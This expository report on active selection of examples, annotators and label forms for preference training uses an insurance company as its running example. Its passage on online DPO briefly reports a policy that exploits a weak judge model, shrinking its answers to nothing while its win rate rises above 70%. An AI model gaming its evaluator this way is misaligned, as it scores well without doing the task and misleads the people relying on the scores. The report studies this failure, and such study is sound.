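Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested selection in online DPO on four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their rule first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most. It then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. Several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as annotators. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

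The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each method. Training on random pairs gave a higher average win rate in 17 of them and training on selected pairs in 10, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Random pairs gave the higher average in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. On general instructions, for example, with the standard GPT-5 as judge, the policy trained on random pairs had a win rate of 54.7%, while the one trained on selected pairs had 49.0%, no better than the starting model.

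Selection prevented some collapses, in which a policy exploits a weak judge and loses its general abilities. In one run, the policy's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, yet its win rate rose above 70%. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and didn't fall with selected ones. But selection didn't reliably prevent collapse. Across the 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. In one of those three, random pairs caused no fall.

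Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without it, a 20.2-fold difference. Oh and colleagues conclude that small gains could hardly justify the extra time, which is reasonable when a model supplies each label in seconds. But if the insurance company's human reviewers compared 64 pairs per cycle at four minutes each, they would need more than four hours, and three more minutes of computing would matter only if the selected pairs were no better than random ones.

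### Do the three experiments conflict?

The experiments differ in so many ways that their headline results do not directly contradict one another:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Most uncertain choice | Largest plausible gap | Largest gap in implicit reward, on varied prompts |
| Source of answers | Current policy | 30 other models | Current policy |
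| Baseline | Offline training | Random pairs from the same 30 models | Online training with random pairs |
| Size of policy | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Measure of success | Win rate | Benchmarks | Win rate and benchmarks |

Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current policy, so their baseline already included online updating. Google DeepMind measured its tenfold saving against a baseline without online updating. The result comparable to Oh and colleagues' would be the gain from information-directed exploration over online training with random pairs.

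Melikidze and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both looked for large gaps, but in different sets of answers. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of very different sizes, which produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so a good rule can find gaps that random selection would usually miss. Oh and colleagues used answers from a single policy, which are probably much more alike. Their rule also relied on the policy's own estimate of the gap and ignored any error in it, while DeltaUCB and DRTS used a separate ensemble. The policy's own estimates may still be useful, since *ActiveDPO* (2026), which also uses the model in training to select pairs, reports gains over existing methods on several real datasets.

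The results for uncertain pairs conflict more seriously. Choosing these pairs helped Asghari and colleagues, but InfoMax, which follows nearly the same principle, did worse than random selection in Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments. This is probably because the two policies learned from the labels in different ways. With DPO, the policy trained only on the uncertain pairs. Asghari and colleagues used the uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, which then scored all 16 answers to each prompt. Much of the policy's training used the highest- and lowest-scoring of these answers, which nobody had compared. The policy could therefore train on answers with very different scores even when people had labeled closely matched ones.

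If this explanation is right, the insurance company should favour uncertain pairs from varied prompts if it is training a reward model, and pairs with large gaps if it is using DPO. No experiment has tested the explanation directly by training policies in both ways on the same selected pairs. Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict, because the policies had 8 and 9 billion parameters, but none of the three experiments used the largest models.

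All three used models in place of human annotators, so the effect on people's work is unknown. Asghari and colleagues' simulator chose answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which their reward model also assumed. Real reviewers may guess on close pairs, disagree about them or take longer over them, any of which would make uncertain pairs less valuable. The simulator was also used to evaluate the final policy, so a policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would have scored higher for them.

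The evidence from human labels is narrower. Both BAL-PM and the algorithm from Zhao and Jun needed fewer labels or improved accuracy on stored datasets of human choices, but neither study trained a policy on the results. Zhao and Jun came closest, using their reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The answers picked using their algorithm scored higher on average than those from all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error, and the judges were again models.

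## Choosing annotators: skill, repeated judgments and disagreement

After the insurance company picks an answer to label, it must decide who will judge the answer and how many times. Redundancy means collecting several judgments of the same example. A second judgment can catch a mistake, but it takes time that a reviewer could have spent judging a new answer.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three reviewers judge an answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five reviewers the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. So a lawyer who is right 90% of the time would be a better buy than the three reviewers, even at three times a reviewer's pay.

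Unanimous verdicts are also more reliable than split ones. If sound and misleading answers are equally common, as they may be among borderline cases, a unanimous verdict from three reviewers is right 93% of the time. A two-to-one verdict is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. The company can collect fewer judgments by asking for a third only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. This produces the same final verdicts as collecting three judgments for every answer, but requires an average of only 2.42 per answer.

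In a random sample where only 5% of answers are misleading, even the answers that all three of these reviewers flag would be sound 60% of the time. Sound answers are so common that the three would unanimously flag more of them than misleading ones.

All these figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of the answers depend on an exclusion clause that most reviewers misread. Each reviewer is right 20% of the time on those answers and 82.5% of the time on the others, which still averages 70%. A majority of three is now right only 75.6% of the time. Adding reviewers makes the majority even more likely to get the exclusion clause wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above 80%, and a single lawyer who is right 90% of the time would be more accurate than any number of these reviewers.

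The correlation between two reviewers' errors in this example is about 0.3. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judgments varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine reviewers then count as 2.7, and an unlimited number as just over three. Reviewers who learned from the same training manual probably share some of its gaps, so the company may gain more from a second reviewer with a different background than from several more with the same one.

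### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The company doesn't know in advance how accurate each reviewer is. It could test them on answers labeled by an expert, but it would have to pay for those labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an alternative that estimates each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among annotators. They developed it to combine several clinicians' verdicts on the same patients.

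Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same large set of borderline answers. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of them, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. If their errors are independent and equally likely on sound and misleading answers, then two reviewers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ satisfy

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Each pair gives one equation, and solving all three puts Ana's accuracy at 90%, Ben's at 80% and Cleo's at 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that reviewers are right more often than not.

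The full model also lets a reviewer be better at recognising one label than another. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, in which the entry π(k, s) is the probability that the annotator gives label s when the true label is k. An algorithm called expectation maximisation (EM) estimates the matrices and the true labels together:

1. It takes the majority verdict on each answer as a first guess at the true label.
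2. It treats the guesses as correct and counts how often each reviewer gave each label, which fills in the confusion matrices. It also records the share q(k) of answers that have each label k.
3. It recalculates the probability that an answer's true label is k, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to q(k) × π₁(k, s₁) × π₂(k, s₂) × …, where s₁ is the first reviewer's verdict, s₂ the second's, and so on.
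4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the guesses until the estimates stop changing.

In the first round, Ana, Ben and Cleo match the majority 88%, 86% and 70% of the time. These figures overstate Ben's and Cleo's accuracy because each reviewer's own vote helps to decide the majority. With enough answers, the estimates in later rounds approach the true values of 90%, 80% and 60%. If Ana then marks a borderline answer as misleading and the other two call it sound, a majority vote would label it sound. The model instead compares 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 for misleading with 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 for sound, which gives a 60% chance that Ana is right.

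The method fails when reviewers share mistakes. In the exclusion-clause example, any two reviewers agree on 70.5% of answers, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 82% when it is actually 70%. A lawyer could reveal the problem by checking a few dozen answers. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) points out that EM also depends heavily on its first guess. Buyers rarely collect more than three to five judgments per example, and *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reports the common criticism that EM improves little on a majority vote with so few judgments.

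### How many judgments each item needs

Karger and colleagues worked out how many judgments per item a buyer needs on a platform where workers come and go, all items are equally hard and every judgment costs the same. If p is the accuracy of a randomly chosen worker, the answer depends on the crowd's collective quality,

q = E[(2p − 1)²],

which is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. To reduce the error rate to ε, a buyer needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) judgments per item in the worst case, and that many are enough. Halving the quality of the crowd therefore doubles the number needed.

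Their method assigns items to workers at random and then estimates who is reliable. Each item's score is the sum of its judgments, weighted by the workers' reliability. Each worker's reliability depends on how well their judgments match the scores of the items they judged. The algorithm alternates between estimating scores and estimating reliability, and leaves out a worker's own judgment of an item when it uses that item to assess the worker.

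Majority voting can need on the order of 1/q² judgments per item. Suppose 10% of workers always know the answer and the rest guess, so q is 0.1. Among 100 votes on one item, about ten come from workers who know the answer, while the guesses typically favor one answer or the other by about nine or ten votes. The right answer therefore starts to stand out only at around 100 votes, which is 1/q². If all workers were equally accurate, a majority vote would be as good as one weighted by accuracy.

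The theorem shows how the required number of judgments grows but doesn't give the number itself. For q = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, the proofs show that a plan fixed in advance needs at least 6.5 judgments per item and that 565 are enough. In a test where 28 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared colours in 50 tasks, the estimated q was 0.175, and the method began to beat majority voting at around eight judgments per task. With fewer judgments, the workers' answers overlap too little to show who is reliable.

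Karger and colleagues also proved that choosing which items get more judgments as the results come in can't improve on this order of growth in the worst case. Asking for a third opinion only after a disagreement still saves a constant fraction of the judgments. The proof relies on workers who can't be rehired and items that are equally hard. Neither condition holds for the insurance company, which can find out which of its reviewers are good and give them more of the work.

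*Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) drops the assumption that items are equally hard. Suppose perfectly careful people would all agree on 90% of items but split 60–40 on the other 10%. The number of judgments needed per item is proportional to 1/(2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 25 for the split items and 1 for the clear ones. A plan fixed in advance has to allow 25 units for every item, because the hard ones haven't been identified yet. An adaptive plan needs an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, about a seventh as many. The paper's algorithm collects a few judgments of every item, settles the clear cases and sends the rest to more workers, but it requires rough knowledge of how difficulty varies across the pool.

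### Relabelling an old example or labelling a new one

When labels are for training, the budget for a second judgment of one answer could instead fund a first judgment of another. In 2008, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found that repeated labelling could help considerably. According to Khetan and colleagues, the 2008 analysis showed that the benefit depends on the cost of an unlabelled example relative to the cost of a label. If every example required a new medical scan, relabelling old ones would often make sense. The insurance company already has 200,000 answers, so its only cost for a new example is the judgment.

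Khetan and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's excess error for a fixed total number of judgments. It is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of judgments per example and β is the average probability that the combined judgments assign to the wrong label. More judgments per example reduce β but leave fewer examples to train on, which is why √r is in the numerator. For equally accurate annotators, the formula gives these values, where lower is better:

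| Annotators' accuracy | One judgment per example | Three judgments per example |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 82.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Above an accuracy of about 82.5%, labelling each example once is best by this measure.

To learn from single labels, Khetan and colleagues first train a classifier on the raw labels and then compare each worker's labels with its predictions. Workers who guess match the predictions less often than accurate workers do. From these comparisons, the method estimates a confusion matrix for each worker and uses it to weight the labels when retraining the classifier. Single labels gave the best results with this method, even when only 20% of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. They also did best with real crowd labels for objects in photographs, on a budget of 35,000 judgments. But when the simulation used ordinary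 EM to assess workers, instead of comparing them with the classifier, results improved as the number of judgments per image rose from one to five, because EM can't assess workers whose judgments never overlap.

The company can also relabel selectively. Suppose reviewers catch every misleading answer but wrongly flag 3% of the sound ones. In a random sample of 1,000 answers with 50 misleading ones, they would flag about 79, and more than a third of those would be sound. If a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates checked only the flagged answers, about one false flag would remain. This would take 8% more judgments, whereas reviewing every answer twice would double the number.

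### More items or more raters in an evaluation

In an evaluation, the choice depends on what the company wants to measure. Suppose it wants an average, such as the share of answers that reviewers call misleading, and has a budget of B judgments to divide among N answers with K raters each. If σ²_item is the variance between answers and σ²_rater the variance between raters of the same answer, the variance of the estimated average is

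σ²_item / N + σ²_rater / (NK) = (K σ²_item + σ²_rater) / B.

A larger K only makes this worse, so each answer should have one rater. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that rating n documents once produced consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

One rater per item is too few to measure how well a model predicts the range of opinion. Suppose that, for every comment in a set, 60% of people would call it toxic. One model correctly predicts 60%, and another wrongly predicts 100%. With one rater per comment, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so the average gap between prediction and observation is 48 points for the correct model and 40 for the wrong one. The wrong model therefore looks better. With 100 raters per comment, the correct model's gap falls to about 4 points, while the wrong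 model's stays at 40.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated this trade-off using datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. Each simulation compared a set of human judgments with responses from two models, one drawn from the same distribution as the human judgments and the other from a distorted version of it. The researchers then checked which combinations of items and raters could reliably tell the models apart, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgments and up to 500 raters per item. For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough with at least one performance measure, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item.

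The paper notes that the usual number of raters, three to five, comes from research on training. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for measuring the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items.

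These numbers may still be too low, because real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to each. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included this in its simulations, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot-safety data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

### Choosing the example and the annotator together

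The best annotator can differ from one answer to the next, so Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning treats each pair of an example and an annotator as a separate purchase. Suppose answer B, about flood damage, takes four minutes to label. A lawyer who is never wrong would provide 0.53 bit of information for $5.73, at $86 an hour. A customer-service worker who is wrong 20% of the time would provide 0.17 bit for $0.80, at $12 an hour. The company should send B to the worker, who provides 0.22 bit per dollar compared with the lawyer's 0.09.

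Suppose the correctness of another flood answer depends on a legal term, and the worker judges it correctly only 55% of the time. The worker's label would provide less than 0.01 bit per dollar, so the lawyer should judge this answer. If the limit is reviewers' hours rather than pay, the lawyer should judge both answers. The chance of a reply also matters, since a lawyer who is too busy to answer half the requests provides half the expected information.

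The optimistic knowledge gradient, which Chen, Lin and Zhou introduced in 2013, chooses which item should get another judgment. Its simplest version assumes that every annotator is conscientious, but that an unknown share of people would call each item positive. The aim is to find out whether that share is above one half. The algorithm starts by treating all shares as equally likely and updates after each vote. It then calculates how much one more vote on each item could raise the probability of a correct final decision.

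An answer with no votes has a 50% chance of a correct decision, which one vote raises to 75%. With two votes to one, the chance is 68.75%. A third vote for the majority would raise it to 81.25%, and a vote for the other side would lower it to 50%. The first outcome has a probability of 60%, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 12.5 − 0.4 × 18.75 = 0. A rule based on expected gain would not buy this vote, for the same reason that a rule that calculates the value of information only one label ahead can stop too early. The optimistic rule uses the gain from the better outcome, 12.5 points, so the value it assigns to another vote is always above zero.

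This rule can waste labels on answers that divide people evenly. When 20 votes are split ten to ten, the rule still gives another vote a score of 8.4 points, compared with 0.8 when all five votes on an answer agree. A fuller version also estimates each worker's reliability and chooses the item and the worker together.

For reward models, Liu and colleagues describe teacher selection, which chooses who makes each comparison. It adds a reliability parameter β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

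P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_a − r_b))).

An annotator with a high β nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward, and one whose β is zero chooses at random. A comparison provides Fisher information of β²p(1 − p) about the difference in rewards, where p is the probability that the annotator chooses the higher-reward answer. When the rewards differ by 1, an annotator with β = 2 provides seven times as much information as one with β = 0.5. When they differ by 3, the less reliable annotator provides almost four times as much as the more reliable one, because near-certain choices provide little information about the size of the difference. The more reliable annotator would pick the better answer 99.8% of the time and the other 82%. The more reliable annotator is still the right choice for finding out which answer is better.

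An annotator's reliability may also depend on the subject. Dual active learning, another method that Liu and colleagues describe, lets β vary by type of prompt and uses D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the annotator together. But all annotators in these models have the same underlying rewards and differ only in how noisily they express them, so someone who consistently wants shorter answers than everyone else would get a low β.

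### When people disagree without making mistakes

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotation errors from human label variation, Barbara Plank's 2022 term for plausible differences between people's judgments. For example, a reviewer who calls an answer misleading after opening the wrong insurance policy has made an error, but two reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether "we cover most flood damage" would lead a customer to expect a new garden wall.

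You can't tell from the labels alone which kind of disagreement has occurred. Gruber and colleagues note that researchers usually decide this by circular reasoning. They treat disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to judge how much of the disagreement is genuine. One alternative is to ask annotators to explain their labels and have people judge whether each explanation is valid. The company could also ask a reviewer to judge the same answer again a week later, since a slip is less likely to recur than a considered opinion.

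If the disagreement is genuine, a majority vote can erase a minority's view. Suppose 30% of customers, many of them reading in a second language, would misunderstand an idiom that the assistant often uses. If one randomly chosen customer judged each answer containing the idiom, 30% of the labels would be "misleading". If three customers judged each answer and the majority decided the label, 21.6% would be, and with 25 customers, less than 2%. Adding raters makes the loss worse through the same arithmetic that raised accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Dawid and Skene's model can add to the loss, because it would rate customers in the minority as less accurate and give their verdicts less weight on every other answer too.

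The company can avoid this by keeping all the votes and training its classifier to predict the 70–30 split. In image experiments that Gruber and colleagues cite, training on such distributions helped classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of data. The company must also change how it selects examples, because uncertainty sampling favours answers on which people are evenly split. Gruber and colleagues describe a proposal to predict how much annotators will disagree about each example, and to label those where the model's uncertainty differs most from this prediction.

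### Whose preferences the labels represent

Recruitment and allocation also determine what a reward model learns. Suppose 80% of one group of customers prefer a short answer to a long one, while 80% of another group prefer the long one. If 90% of the comparisons come from the first group, the short answer wins 74% of the time and its reward is about 1 higher. If each group supplies half, the rewards are equal. The customers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the company has to decide whether it wants an average over its customers, a separate reward for each group, or something else. Liu and colleagues regard this choice of target as the central statistical problem raised by differences between annotators.

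Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the choice explicit when there are too few human labels to go round. In their study, an AI system predicts every person's choices, and human labels replace some of the predictions. If p̂ is the predicted probability that person i prefers the first answer and y is 1 or 0 according to the person's actual choice, the utility of the labels for that person is

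U_i = 1 − (1/M) Σ E(p̂ − y)²,

where M is the number of comparisons per person and the sum covers those without a human label. The total welfare to maximise is

J = Σ w_i (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ,

with a logarithm in place of the power when ρ is 0. The weight w_i is larger for people the developer wants to prioritise, and ε is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. When ρ is 1, an improvement counts equally whoever receives it, and lower values favour people whose preferences the labels represent badly.

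The method repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is approximately

(s/M) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ−1),

where s is the squared error that a human label is expected to remove. With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts about twice as much for a person with a utility of 0.75 as for one with 0.90. To estimate s before anyone has supplied a label, the method compares the prediction with the average prediction of three other language models. If the first model gives a probability of 0.9 and the others average 0.4, s is 0.49. If they all say 0.5, s is only 0.25. The method therefore targets confident predictions that are probably wrong, which uncertainty sampling would skip.

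Ding and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with written profiles standing in for people. The "human" labels were synthetic preferences from an existing dataset, which they revealed only for the comparisons the method chose. A randomly chosen 10% of the profiles had priority, and the method could obtain these labels for 20% of the comparisons. They then trained a small language model with DPO on a mix of revealed and AI-generated labels.

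The evaluation measured how well the trained model predicted the preferences of people in its training data and of new people. The policy recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that would have come from replacing all the AI-generated labels with the dataset's, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM and 40–49% for entropy. In absolute terms, the policy's advantage over BAL-PM was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

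The priorities changed who benefited from the labels much more than they changed the trained model. With ρ at 1, doubling the priority group's weight raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and gave it more than a third of the labels. The researchers varied the priorities on two collections of profiles. After training, each measure of how well the model predicted its training profiles' preferences differed by at most 0.13 points between settings. The method still beat random and entropy-based selection by at least 0.37 points on these collections, so most of its benefit probably came from finding wrong AI labels.

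In a small test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited the profiles. The method's average rank was about the same as that of training on all the dataset's labels, though the latter came first more often. The profiles described fictional people, so the test doesn't show whether the method would represent real minorities better.

### One written standard or many people

A company can reduce disagreement by writing down what counts as misleading and having a few experts apply the rules. This suits questions the company can settle itself, such as whether an answer contradicts the policy. A label that departs from the rules is then an error a supervisor can correct, and if the experts are accurate, few examples need more than one judgment. Written rules also let customers or a regulator see them and object. When the rules change, the company knows which labels to revise.

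With a standard, people disagree while writing it rather than while labeling, and anyone who doesn't help write it has little influence on the labels. Experts with similar training may also make the same mistakes, as the reviewers did with the exclusion clause, and their close agreement would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

Broad sampling suits questions about how people react to an answer. To learn whether customers will misunderstand an idiom, the company needs to ask customers rather than a lawyer, and the range of their reactions is part of the result. This requires more people, and careless annotators are harder to detect because they can look like dissenters. Random recruitment also finds few members of small groups. To hear from 30 people in a group that makes up 5% of its customers, the company would have to recruit about 600 customers at random, or recruit from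 that group deliberately and weight the results.

The insurance company's question of whether an answer is misleading combines both kinds. The company could have one or two lawyers check each selected answer against the policy, with a third opinion when they disagree. For a smaller set of answers, it could ask a broad sample of customers what they think the policy covers after reading the answer, and keep every response. If an answer passes the lawyers' check but leaves 30% of customers expecting cover they don't have, it needs rewriting, even though a majority of each group would call it sound.

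## Choosing the form of the label

After spending four minutes checking an answer against the policy, a lawyer can record the result in several ways. Clicking "misleading" takes a second, while rewriting the answer takes much longer but gives the company far more information. The table lists the main forms of label and the assumed time for each at the insurance company, including reading.

| Form | Minutes | What it reveals | How it typically goes wrong |
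|---|---|---|---|
| Class ("misleading") | 4 | Which side of a line the answer falls on | Reviewers draw the line in different places |
| Score (6 out of 10) | 4 | How good the answer is | Reviewers use the scale differently, or drift over time |
| Comparison | 4 | Which of two answers is better | Reviewers guess on close pairs, and both answers may be bad |
| Ranking of four answers | 10 | The order of six pairs | Reviewers place the middle answers carelessly |
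| Marking the first wrong step | 5 | Where the answer fails | Reviewers disagree about where the trouble starts |
| Rationale | 6 | Why the reviewer gave a verdict | The stated reason may not be the real one |
| Critique | 10 | What is wrong, in words | Reviewers describe a small fault and miss a serious one |
| Correction | 10 | What a better version looks like | Reviewers fix what is quick to fix |
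| Demonstration | 40 | One good answer, written from scratch | The model copies the writer's quirks |
| Labelling rule | 60 | A label for every answer that fits the rule | One mistake affects thousands of labels |

### Information per minute

The company can compare these forms, as it compares examples, by information gain per minute. For a question with two equally likely answers and an annotator who is right with probability q, the gain is

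1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A comparison that annotators get right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, and it can reach that limit only if the reviewer is never wrong.

Suppose the assistant calculates a customer's payout in 16 steps and gets the total wrong. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step, naming it correctly provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information. A reviewer who names the right step 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random, provides 1.95 bits on average.

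| Label | Accuracy | Bits | Minutes | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of a close pair | 75% | 0.19 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Comparison of a clearer pair | 95% | 0.71 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Pass or fail | 90% | 0.53 | 4 | 0.13 |
| First wrong step of 16 | 70% | 1.95 | 12 | 0.16 |

Small changes in time or accuracy can reverse the ranking. If finding the wrong step took 20 minutes, it would provide 0.10 bit per minute, less than the verdict does. The verdict's figure also depends on half the answers being misleading. If only 5% are, even a perfect verdict provides 0.29 bit on average.

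Scores provide less information than their scales allow. A score on a ten-point scale can convey up to 3.3 bits, but it provides only about 0.5 bit about an answer's true quality if reviewers' errors vary as much as true quality does and both are normally distributed.

The number of bits in a label is an imperfect measure of its usefulness because it includes details nobody needs. A rewritten answer of 100 words contains hundreds of bits, most of them about phrasing. The bits can also answer the wrong question. Comparisons, however many, can't show whether the better answer is fit to send. Some training methods can't use all the information in a label. For example, training a model only to predict whether a payout is right makes no use of the location of the mistake. The calculation is most useful for choosing between forms that answer the same question, such as scores and comparisons of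 the same answers.

### When comparing beats scoring

Suppose reviewers compared two answers by silently scoring both and picking the one with the higher score. The comparison would then contain 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the two scores if the answers were nearly equal, and less if they were further apart.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested whether people work this way. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to score items one at a time or compare them in pairs. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong order. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those tasks the "error" is how often workers disagreed.

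| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Seconds, comparing | Seconds, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 | 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 | 144 |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 | 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 | 134 |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 | 342 |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 | 185 |

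Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, so people don't seem to compare by subtracting scores. In every task except the taglines, the median time to complete the whole task by comparing was less than 64% of the median time by scoring. For close pairs, the time saved would make up for the coarser answers even if comparing were no more accurate.

Shah and colleagues also combined five workers' judgments into estimates for three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three. They also gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes, and about equally accurate values for spelling mistakes.

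Their theory covers d items and n judgments spread evenly over them. If scores have random errors with standard deviation σ_c, the average squared error per item is σ_c²d/n. The error for comparisons with noise σ lies between b₁σ²d/n and b₂σ²d/n, where b₁ and b₂ depend only on the noise and the range of true qualities. Both errors scale as d/n, so the better form doesn't depend on the number of items or the size of the budget. Comparing gives a lower error if b₂σ² is less than σ_c², and scoring does if b₁σ² is greater than σ_c².

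These conditions leave most real cases undecided. Suppose qualities run from −1 to 1 and σ is 1. With the constants in an earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), σ_c must be above about 100 for the theorem to show that comparing is better. That version also gives more practical advice, which is to try both forms on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

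### Adding comparisons to verdicts

The company can also ask both kinds of question. In *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017), Kane, Lovett and colleagues let a learner ask for an example's class or ask which of two examples is further to one side of the boundary between classes. The insurance company's second question would be "Which of these answers is closer to being misleading?"

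Comparisons can make a search practical when labels alone would take too long. With labels alone, reviewers needed about 250 checks for an even chance of finding the short temporary fault among 500 stretches of the timeline. If answers got steadily worse as the fault approached and steadily better after it, comparing two neighbouring stretches in the middle would show which side the fault was on. Repeating this on the remaining half each time would find the fault in nine comparisons.

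Kane and colleagues give a general procedure for a linear classifier with two features, which divides the pool with a straight line. With labels alone, the worst case requires labelling essentially every example. With comparisons, the learner repeats these steps:

1. It draws 30 unlabelled examples at random and requests their labels.
2. It uses comparisons to find the example in each class that is closest to the boundary.
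3. From each of these two examples, it draws lines to the neighbouring corners of the smallest convex shape that contains the drawn examples of that class.
4. It gives that class to every example in the wedge between the lines, without asking anyone.

The last step is safe because both lines lead away from the boundary, so everything between them does too. Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of settling half the remaining examples. Labeling the company's 200,000 answers would take about 18 halvings, which would require no more than about 2,200 questions on average.

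The number of questions needed depends on the inference dimension, k, which is the smallest number such that, in any set of k examples, the label of at least one always follows from the answers about the others. The inference dimension is 3 for cutoffs and 5 for a line separating two classes. Labelling n examples takes at most on the order of k log k × log n questions.

With three or more features, k can be infinite. Examples can be arranged so that many candidate classifiers label them differently but put them all in the same order, so comparisons can't distinguish between the classifiers. The saving returns if no example is very close to the boundary, or if a few digits are enough to describe each feature. These proofs assume that annotators never make mistakes, though *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to noisy answers.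 The insurance company would struggle most with near-ties, because the procedure depends on them and reviewers judge them least reliably.

### One model for every form

To choose between forms as different as a comparison and a rewrite, a system needs to know what each one implies about the same thing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every form as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who roughly prefers options with higher reward. The probability of choosing option c is

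P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum covers all the options, β measures how reliably the person picks the best one, and ψ translates an option into the behaviour it stands for. With two answers as the options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a demonstration, the options are all the answers the person could have written. For a correction, they are all the edits the person could have made. Jeon and colleagues, who work on robots, even include switching the machine off, which implies that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

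A system can combine all the forms of label by using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the possible reward functions after each response. It can also calculate the expected information gain from each form and request the one with the highest gain, or the highest gain per minute.

Suppose the company considers eight reward functions equally likely, each favouring a different style of answer. A flawless demonstration would provide 3 bits of information, enough to identify the right function, while a comparison could provide at most 1. Once only two styles remain, either form provides at most 1 bit, and the comparison takes far less time.

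Jeon and colleagues found this pattern in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on three colours. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly at first and then added little, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. Choosing the better form at each step combined the two advantages. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and the experiment measured progress per question rather than per minute. If a demonstration takes 40 minutes and a comparison takes four, the company would gain at most 0.08 bit per minute from a demonstration and 0.25 from a comparison with no errors, so comparisons could be the better choice from the start. At 75% accuracy, the gain from a comparison would fall to 0.05 bit per minute, and a demonstration would again be the better first choice.

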